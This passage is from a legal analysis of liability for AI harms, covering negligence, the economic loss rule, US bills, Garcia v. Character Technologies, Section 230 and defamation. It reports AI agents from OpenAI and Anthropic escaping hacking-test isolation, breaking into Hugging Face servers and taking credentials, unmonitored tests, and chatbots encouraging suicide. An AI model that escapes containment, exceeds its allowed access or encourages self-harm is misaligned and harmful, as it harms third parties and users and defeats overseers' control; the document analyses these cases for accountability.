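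The second gap is purely financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, a person who has suffered no injury or property damage usually cannot recover such a loss in negligence. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to guard against that loss, even though it was easy to foresee. The judges worried that they would be unable to set a sensible limit on liability, because each business's lost trade causes losses for others.

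An AI agent that disables a payment company for a day would produce the same pattern. Thousands of shops would lose sales without any damage to their stock or premises, and most would probably have no claim. Hugging Face's position is less clear because it had to rebuild machines and pay forensic specialists, and courts disagree on whether interference with data or software counts as property damage. Any of its customers who lost only working time would have a weaker claim.

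The rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss also has exceptions. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care even though he lost only money, and American law has a similar exception for careless misstatements. That exception does not help the victim of a break-in, who has not relied on any statement.

A legislature can close the gap by defining harm more broadly. The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in September 2025 by Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, counts financial injury as harm. For a business that an AI agent has shut down, that definition may matter more than how careful the bill requires developers to be.

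### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was absent. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of preventing the accident (B). An owner who fails to take precautions is careless if B is less than P times L.

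Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the formula works better with the change in probability. A precaution is one that reasonable care requires if

cost of the precaution < (probability without it − probability with it) × loss.

Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking skills. For $200,000 it could have specialists check that the test environment really is isolated from the internet. The check would cut the chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.5%. (All these figures are invented.)

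| | Loss of $30 million | Loss of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the check (2%) | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss with the check (0.5%) | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss that the check prevents | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of the check | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Does reasonable care require it? | Yes | No |

Skipping the check becomes unreasonable when the potential loss exceeds about $13.3 million, which is $200,000 divided by 1.5%. If the developer skips the check and the $10 million loss occurs, the victim gets nothing under this theory, because skipping it was reasonable.

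The formula includes losses to other people, which a company considering only its own finances would ignore. Liability is supposed to make the company take those losses into account, but the economic loss rule weakens this effect. Suppose $21 million of the $30 million is lost trade for which nobody can sue. The developer then expects to pay at most 2% of $9 million, or $180,000, in damages. It would save money by skipping a check that is worth $450,000 to everyone combined.

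Judges seldom give juries the formula and normally ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. The numbers it requires are also hard to estimate. The three break-ins in Anthropic's first review work out at about one in 47,000 test runs. A court should consider the risk of the whole programme rather than this small risk per run, because a developer pays once for an isolation check that protects thousands of runs. Three incidents are too few for a good estimate of how often the next generation of models will break in.

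A claimant can sometimes argue that a company breached its duty without precise numbers. Of everything in OpenAI's August account, the decision not to run its existing monitoring system on the hacking tests looks most like a breach, because extending that system would probably have cost little compared with building a new one. American rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using a defendant's later improvements to prove carelessness, so the claimant would have to focus on what the July version of the system could have caught.

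Even a careful developer will sometimes cause harm. In the example, the check still leaves an expected loss of $150,000, and if the break-in happens anyway, the victim bears the whole $30 million. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which the developer also pays for the remaining harm.

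### How lawmakers have worded the duty

A statute can settle some of these questions in advance by stating who owes a duty, to whom and for which harms. One vetoed bill and three federal drafts show how much the wording varies.

| Text and stage | Harm it addresses | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (passed and vetoed, 2024) | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million from certain causes | The state attorney general |
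| Trump America AI Act, Title I (discussion draft, March 2026) | Foreseeable harm to users | The Federal Trade Commission |
| Senate negotiators' bill (unpublished draft, September 2026) | Catastrophic risks | The federal government, which could block a release |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft, October 2026) | Harm that AI agents cause to third parties | The people harmed |

SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", which included attacks with biological weapons and very damaging cyberattacks on infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Wiener softened this requirement in August 2024 after criticism from the industry, including Anthropic. The change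 was substantial because a developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to give assurance that its model is safe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He objected more to the bill's coverage than to a duty of care itself. None of the incidents of summer 2026 would have come near the bill's threshold for harm.

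Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the Trump America AI Act on 18 March 2026. The bill is nearly 300 pages long and includes proposals from both parties, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Title I, as quoted by ArcaMax, would require developers to "exercise reasonable care" in designing and operating chatbots, to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Blackburn's office, describes the duty more broadly, as applying to AI developers generally.

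In either version, the duty protects users. Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that attacked it, so Title I would not have protected it. According to MeriTalk, the harm must also be tied to how the system is designed to operate. A developer could argue that an agent that escaped from a test was not operating as designed.

The emphasis on users makes more sense for the problem Senator Blackburn seems to have had in mind. Her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* presents the duty of care first of all as protection for children, and mentions recent verdicts against social media companies in California and New Mexico. Title IV of the draft would put a similar duty on online platforms for features that keep minors online.

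Victims would do better under Title VII, which lets private parties sue developers over harmful AI systems, mainly through product-defect claims. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), reads the draft as also allowing negligence claims and as covering financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. A breach of Title I would instead count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the Federal Trade Commission handles. When the firm wrote, two days after the draft's release, Blackburn had not formally introduced it.

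The Senate negotiators' draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is running the talks with the Texas Republican Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. At the time of the report, they had not published a text or settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests.

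Blocking a release works before anyone is hurt and does not depend on a victim being willing to sue. This is a large advantage for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage afterwards. But officials have to predict what a model will do, and if they wrongly predict harm, they keep a useful product off the market. Blocking releases would also have done little about the summer's break-ins, because they happened during testing.

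A duty to design "with the goal" of preventing something could also be weaker than a duty of reasonable care, because a developer might satisfy it by showing what it was trying to achieve, even if its efforts fell short of reasonable care. Much would depend on the final wording and on whether a developer could still be sued over a model that had passed the government's tests. In ordinary negligence law, compliance with a regulation helps a defendant but does not by itself rule out liability.

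On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of her CLAIM Act for discussion, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The name is short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A company like Hugging Face would clearly benefit.

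How much such a law helps victims depends on what they must still prove. A statute that creates only a duty of reasonable care towards third parties would establish the first element of negligence for Hugging Face, but the company would still have to show what OpenAI should have done differently, and pay lawyers and experts to find out. A statute that makes developers liable for whatever their agents do would spare Hugging Face that work, but would also make careful developers liable for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day, so Democrats in the two chambers were addressing rather different problems.

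### General duties and lists of duties

Lawmakers can also tell companies exactly what to do. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, does this for companion chatbots, which are built to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

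A company can quickly check whether it meets most of SB 243's specific requirements, and a court can see from the records whether the reminders appeared. But a chatbot could meet these requirements, issuing every reminder on time, and still encourage a teenager to stop eating. A general duty of care would cover that behaviour if it was foreseeable. SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured user in California may be able to rely on both the statute and the general duty. The statute also uses some general language, requiring operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

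Lists of specific duties also go out of date quickly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, tries to address this in a model bill for legislatures, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). The bill sets specific duties, such as publishing safety figures and reminding users that a chatbot is not a person, and lets the attorney general adopt new rules as technology and business practices change. This keeps the rules current if the attorney general has the staff and interest to update them. A general duty of care needs no updating, because the meaning of "reasonable" changes with what companies know.

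The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft from Senator Warner's office, mixes the two methods. It lists duties for agents acting on a user's behalf, including one not to pass on the user's authority without express and specific consent. The provider would have to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the Federal Trade Commission could remove repeat offenders from a register. The arrangement resembles O'Keefe's proposal for law-following AI, with the company answering for the agent's conduct. These duties would have helped Hugging Face little, since they mostly govern the agent's dealings with its own user.

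### Is "reasonable" too vague for AI?

Developers object that a duty of reasonable care gives them very little guidance. A surgeon can ask what other surgeons do, but AI companies disagree about basic matters such as how to contain an agent or how much testing is enough, and practice changes within months. A developer may therefore learn what the law required only after the damage, when a jury decides with hindsight. It might respond by holding back useful products or spending money on paperwork that looks good in court.

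The objection is weak where a company failed to use a safeguard it already had or did not act on its own staff's warnings. It is much stronger for questions such as whether a developer should have trained a model differently to make it less reckless. There is no agreed method for doing that, and honest experts could testify for either side.

Industry standards might supply some of the missing detail about what reasonable care requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes that some states have proposed safe harbours for companies that follow such practices. But the framework is mainly about process. Its advice to identify, measure and manage risks is sensible, but it doesn't specify how well a company should seal off a hacking test, which a jury might have to decide.

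Following common industry practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, if every AI developer skipped monitoring on its riskiest tests, all of them might be negligent.

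In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes creating settled practice by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products and would develop technical and ethical standards for each field. Courts already rely heavily on professional custom in medical cases, so these standards could make it much clearer what counts as reasonable care. The scheme would take years to set up, however, and would let engineers write the standard by which courts judge them.

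Supporters of a general duty also point out that judges applied reasonable care to railways, cars and aircraft before anyone had settled how to run them safely, and that the standard became more definite case by case. That process depends on cases reaching a judgment, and many end in private settlements, as the suits over teenage suicides against the chatbot company Character.AI and its partner Google did in early 2026. The Institute for Law & AI published a statement to senators warning that courts may respond slowly because they can rule only on the facts before them. AI companies now release several generations of models in the time one lawsuit takes.

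The safety policies that companies publish may be the most useful measure of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider the quality of a developer's policy, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, though none of these factors would have been conclusive. American courts often treat a defendant's internal rules similarly, as evidence of what care was practicable. If OpenAI ignores its new rule on pausing work within 30 minutes of a severe alarm, a claimant could use that rule as evidence against it.

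Judging developers by their own policies gives them a reason to promise less. It is harder to show that a developer broke a vague policy than a strict one, so a court also has to consider how good the policy is. Comparing it with competitors' policies helps somewhat. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, so they must at least have one.

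In the article *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to impose a duty of care towards minors and to make chatbot companies demonstrate their care through safety evaluations with published results. The group notes that companies kept only about half of the general safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. It also argues that such a law could likely have led OpenAI to catch failures in ChatGPT for Teens, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media had found unreliable at directing young people in crisis to help. That is plausible, since outside testers did find the problem. But an evaluation only covers the situations that somebody thought to test, and a court would still have to decide how many failures a reasonable company may accept before releasing a product.

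## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

When a family sues over a chatbot's conversations with someone who later died, the company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case before a jury can decide how many failures a reasonable company may accept. It argues that the chatbot is a service, so the rules on defective products do not apply, and that its words are speech, so the Constitution rules out any liability.

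The difference between products and services comes from state tort law. The maker of a defective product may have to pay damages even if nobody proves it was careless, while a service provider normally pays only for negligence. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot more thoroughly than its competitors do, and a design flaw still leads the chatbot to encourage a user's self-harm. The family can base its case on the flaw if the chatbot is a product, but if it is a service, the family has to show what the developer should have done differently, and may not be able to.

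Software does not fit well as either a product or a service. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as tangible property and excludes services. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the Restatement's drafters recorded that many commentators wanted software to count as a product. Two bills that have been introduced, the federal AI LEAD Act and New Jersey's A5607, would settle the classification by statute.

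In California, where a court has coordinated a dozen suits against OpenAI, the company has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a judge accepted this description, the negligence claims would still stand in *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, plead both negligence and strict product liability. A contributor to the National Law Review therefore goes too far in thinking the description would decide the litigation.

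A successful free-speech defence would defeat both kinds of claim, because the First Amendment overrides state tort law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest American ruling on these labels came in the case of a Florida teenager, Sewell Setzer III. In April 2023, when he was 14, he downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He had romantic and sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones* and also used a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A human therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

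In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a character based on Daenerys Targaryen that he could come home to her right now. The character urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. The founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google. Google declined to release it, citing its safety policies. They left to start Character Technologies, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

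All the defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* asked for dismissal. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed an order letting nearly all the claims proceed.

To decide whether the app was a product, Conway started from cases in which courts had refused to treat ideas as products, including suits over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app was distracting. Garcia objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to the app itself, which did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate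 human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller rely on the rights of its young male customers. But the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words that a model strings together are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that they were at that stage. She left the question open, so later accounts that treat it as settled overstate the ruling.

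Conway also found that the company owed Setzer a duty of care. It had no special relationship with him, since it never had custody of him, but it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. Google stayed in the case for allegedly supplying part of the product and helping with the wrong. The judge rejected only the claim for intentionally causing Garcia emotional distress. She found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, which typically requires offensive physical contact. She added that the claim would have failed anyway because the conduct was aimed at Setzer and his mother was not there to witness it.

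The case never reached a jury. CNN's Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

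The ruling remains one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and no appeals court reviewed it. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's constitutional analysis "cursory" on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

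### Separating the design from the words

Conway linked the design to the death by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That test seems too generous to claimants, because every sentence a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. It would be more useful to ask what the company would have had to change to avoid liability, and whether a court would have to condemn an idea to demand that change.

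Zane Shamblin's case, one of those coordinated in California, shows how this would work. According to a law-journal post, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), he told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot allegedly replied with an affectionate farewell and told him he had done well.

His family could argue that the software should have recognised the danger, stopped the conversation and directed him to a crisis line. This is a complaint about design, since a court could accept it without taking a position on suicide. If the family argued instead that no chatbot should ever describe suicide as a reasonable choice, it would be objecting to an idea, and the same argument would also apply to novels and works of philosophy.

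A complaint that is harder to classify is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be so agreeable that it went along with whatever a user proposed. Agreeableness looks like a property of a machine because it affects conversations on every subject, testers can measure it, and nobody at OpenAI chose the words of that farewell. But tone is also part of what a text communicates. The claim would probably be stronger if internal records showed that the company had tuned the model to keep people talking rather than to convey a message.

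Courts drew similar lines for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat its contents as a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot that calculates a drug dose resembles a chart, while one that plays a queen from a television series is more like a novel. That likeness would have made Garcia's case harder if it had continued.

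### The First Amendment argument and its critics

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Applied to a lawsuit over a chatbot, the defence needs four premises:

1. What the chatbot writes is expression, like the contents of a book or a film.
2. Somebody has rights in that expression, either the developer who shaped it or the users who want to read it.
3. An award of damages burdens those rights, because a company facing such awards will restrict what its chatbot writes.
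4. The words do not belong to a category that the Constitution leaves unprotected, such as incitement or obscenity.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Character Technologies relied on all of this in *Garcia* and pointed out that courts had repeatedly dismissed suits blaming media companies for suicides and killings.

Lawyers disagree most about the first premise. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold (2026) argues that a model's output is speech and that letting the government decide what answers people may get is clearly worse than treating it as such. Another AEI article, *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), criticised Conway for leaving the point open. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) cited the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to support the claim that the First Amendment protects AI outputs. *Moody* does not establish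 that, because it was about how social media companies select posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently if a company left that selection to an AI tool, and Conway relied on her opinion. In August 2026 a federal judge in California similarly told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

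A briefing that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in a House office building on 22 September focused on the second premise. All three speakers thought that chatbots involve some speech rights but disagreed about how far those rights extend. Barthold, by then at NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, deliberately put users first. People have a right to read Aristotle, he said, although Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. They also have a right to the tools of speech, which is why a state cannot target a newspaper by taxing its ink and paper. Developers' rights came third, but he defined them broadly enough to include how readily a model agrees with its user. If he is right, the complaint that ChatGPT was overly agreeable concerns expression.

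Megan Iorio of EPIC replied to the same opening question that some of the things developers do to create a chatbot are expressive and "a lot of them are not". She too worried about officials controlling which viewpoints people see. EPIC has a stake in what counts as expressive, since it helped to create the model for the People-First Chatbot Act, which two House members introduced in July, as EPIC (2026) announced. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, agreed with Barthold about users' rights but stressed that the First Amendment "has never been absolute". She wanted to know when a harmful answer could lead to liability, and whether the developer, the deployer or a supplier of safety tools should bear it.

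Damages can burden speech, as the Supreme Court recognised in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). But in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) it let a source sue newspapers that had broken a promise of confidentiality, because the legal rule applied to everyone, not just the press. A duty to design products safely also applies to everyone. Developers can answer that the newspapers in *Cohen* had made a promise, whereas a suit over a chatbot's farewell would penalise the company for the content of a message.

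State courts have tested the fourth premise in cases against people. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court held that the state could punish a man for assisting suicides but not merely for encouraging them. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman whose messages and calls had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. Encouragement by a human speaker therefore has some constitutional protection in some places. A chatbot that supplies practical help would be harder to defend.

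A pending federal case in Florida may bring another ruling. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

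### Section 230 and text that a model composes

Online platforms have a separate defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta.

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. A chatbot's developer seems to fit that definition, because no other person wrote the answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a member of Congress, thinks it does not cover chatbots, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, GZERO Media reported.

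On the other side, Reason reports that Goldman and another law professor, Jess Miers, argue that users help create the output through their prompts. Developers can also argue that a model only remixes what other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal responds that this argument fails if the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The argument about prompts is stronger when a user dictates nearly the whole text, and weaker in Shamblin's case because he did not write his own farewell.

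Court decisions so far mostly favour claimants, at least early in a case. In March 2026, the judge in *Bouck v. Meta* refused, at that early stage, to apply Section 230 to Meta's generative tools for advertisers. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that such a tool is neutral because it works the same way for lawful and unlawful advertisements. That objection is incomplete, because a tool can treat every customer alike and still write the offending sentence. A writer for Lawfare compares chatbot answers with *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, an earlier appeals-court case in which Section 230 did not protect a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors.

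The Grok images of early 2026 involve both hosting images and helping to make them. X has a good claim to protection when it only hosts a picture that a user made elsewhere. When Grok alters a photograph, xAI has helped make the new image, even though a user supplied the original and asked for the change. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI over such images, in a case that could test the law's limits (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

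Developers also have a tactical reason to avoid Section 230, because it is awkward to tell one court that a chatbot's words are the company's own protected expression and another that they are someone else's information. A federal appeals court relied on this conflict in ruling against TikTok in 2024, holding that Section 230 does not cover recommendations that count as a platform's own expression. Developers can reduce the conflict by invoking users' rights to receive the text. Character Technologies did that in *Garcia*, and Conway's order contains no Section 230 defence.

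Congress could settle the matter with a short statute. Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have excluded generative AI from that immunity. Fortune (2025) reported that Ted Cruz, now one of the Senate's negotiators on an AI bill, objected and that Hawley's bill did not pass. A state law such as New Jersey's A5607 could not do the same, because a state can decide what counts as a product under its own tort law but cannot remove a federal immunity or a constitutional right.

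### Defamation by chatbot

Defamation law already makes people liable for certain statements, so a claimant does not have to present the harm as a design defect. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that damages a person's reputation. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

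*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a story ChatGPT invented that linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, the day before Conway signed her order. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented answers showed neither negligence nor actual malice. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company had little reason to risk a bad precedent on Section 230 when it could win without it.

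*Walters* was an easy case for OpenAI, because the journalist who received the false answer did not believe it and never published it. The court's reasoning about warnings would be much less convincing if an employer had rejected a job applicant over a similar answer. Companies sell chatbots as sources of information, and readers cannot tell from a general warning about mistakes which statements to doubt.

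The Munich court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 took a stricter view and treated the summaries as Google's own content, Techdirt reported. The summaries had confused two publishers with disreputable companies and tied them to scams, though none of the linked pages made those connections. Google did not respond adequately to a warning letter, and the court issued a temporary injunction barring it from repeating the claims. The ruling has little direct weight in America because it was made under German law, which has no equivalent of the First Amendment.

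The activist Robby Starbuck is trying to overcome the actual-malice rule in a suit against Google. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a "sensational" theory in which the output of Google's own chatbot allegedly revealed what the company knew. However, a chatbot's account of what its developer knew is poor evidence because it may be made up, like the original falsehood. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of its models' break-ins after relying too heavily on what Claude said about itself. It would be far more persuasive to prove that a claimant had told the company about a specific falsehood and that the company had let its chatbot keep repeating it.

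### Why a break-in is different

OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and took credentials. A legal claim over this would not depend on any idea the agents expressed, and no reader had a right to receive the stolen credentials. Computer code can count as speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court allowed restrictions aimed at what code does. Section 230 would also be little help to OpenAI, since Hugging Face's claim would not treat the company as the publisher of someone else's information.

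The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has also treated an agent's access to a computer as an act. According to Techdirt, it held in the summer of 2026 that, under the federal hacking statute, a person accesses the computer, not the AI agent. It is harder to decide which person that is. Even Barthold, who found the legal position of chatbots fairly straightforward, told the September briefing that agents complicate things.

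Calling a model a product might still not bring it under product rules, which generally apply to things that a company sells or distributes. One of the models involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so Hugging Face might have to rely on negligence instead.

Some acts by AI agents also consist of words. The owner of the German wiki could object to the roughly 17,000 posts there regardless of their content. But if an agent posted a false accusation against a named person, that person's claim would be about the content, and it would raise the same questions about speech and fault as *Walters*.

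## Defective products and strict liability

Even if a chatbot counts as a product, a person injured by it normally has to show a defect to hold the developer liable. The maker of a kitchen knife, for example, owes nothing to a cook who slips. A defect can be a fault in one particular item, a dangerous design shared by the whole line, or a lack of proper instructions and warnings. Claims about AI models mostly concern design, since everyone who uses a given version gets the same model.

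People in the debate over AI use "strict liability" to mean several different rules. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would still require that the product be defective. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would drop that requirement and make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would drop it only after a catastrophe. The three invented cases below show how much the results differ.

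| Case | AI LEAD Act | New Jersey A5607 | Institute's catastrophe bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man follows a sensible running plan from a chatbot and sprains his ankle | No claim, because nothing was defective | A claim, if a court reads the text literally | No claim |
| A chatbot with poor safeguards encourages a teenager to harm herself | A claim, if a safer design was available | A claim | No claim for a single injury |
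| A carefully tested agent escapes and shuts down a region's power grid | A claim only with proof of a defect | No claim for people who were not users | A claim without proof of a defect |

### What the AI LEAD Act requires

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S.2937, on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. The committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley's comparison with toy cars, where parents can sue the maker if a defective car injures their child. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action on the bill.

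A developer would be liable if the claimant proved any one of these, and that it caused the harm:

1. The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. It did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
3. It made a specific promise about the system, known as an express warranty, and the system did not live up to it.
4. When the developer sold or distributed the system, it was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse.

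The bill applies the term strict liability only to the claim about a defective condition. A developer would lose on that claim even if it had "exercised all possible care". The claims about design and warnings are based on ordinary negligence.

The bill defines "design" broadly to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer could not easily argue that unplanned behaviour was outside the design.

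To win a defective design claim, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The drafting is confusing because the bill ties this requirement to the negligence claim about design but describes it in words taken from the strict liability claim. Claimants would argue that strict liability needs no alternative design, while developers would argue that every design claim needs one. If the developers are right, the bill is much less strict than it looks, because comparing a design with a better one is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

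A claimant would not need to show an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill never defines this phrase. The Restatement (Third) of Torts gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to hurt children. The toy has little value, and its maker could not make it safe without turning it into a different toy. An app built only to undress people in photographs would probably qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly would not.

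### Testing the design rule

*St. Clair v. X.AI*, a 2026 case in a New York federal court, fits the rule well. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only the chatbot's creator, and her claims include strict liability for defective design.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a woman suing xAI over an edited image of her in revealing clothes could argue that the company should have foreseen requests for such edits. As the alternative design, she could cite the block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes, which X introduced in January 2026. The block may also stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue, but that drawback seems small next to the harm. xAI could blame the users who typed the requests, but this would not help it much, because the bill covers misuse that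 a developer could reasonably foresee.

Conversations about suicide require a closer weighing of benefits and harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 out of a million conversations are dangerous, and that a developer could add a detector that recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector would catch 900 dangerous conversations and interrupt 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 for each dangerous conversation it caught. A design without the detector looks defective if the interruption is only a message with a crisis line number, but a jury could reasonably see it differently if the company locked accounts or called the police.

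The rule works less well for agents that break into computers. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless, but no developer has a training method that reliably removes recklessness without making the model less useful. A claimant would do better to propose an alternative outside the model, such as stricter limits on an agent's network access. The bill's definition of an AI system probably covers such limits.

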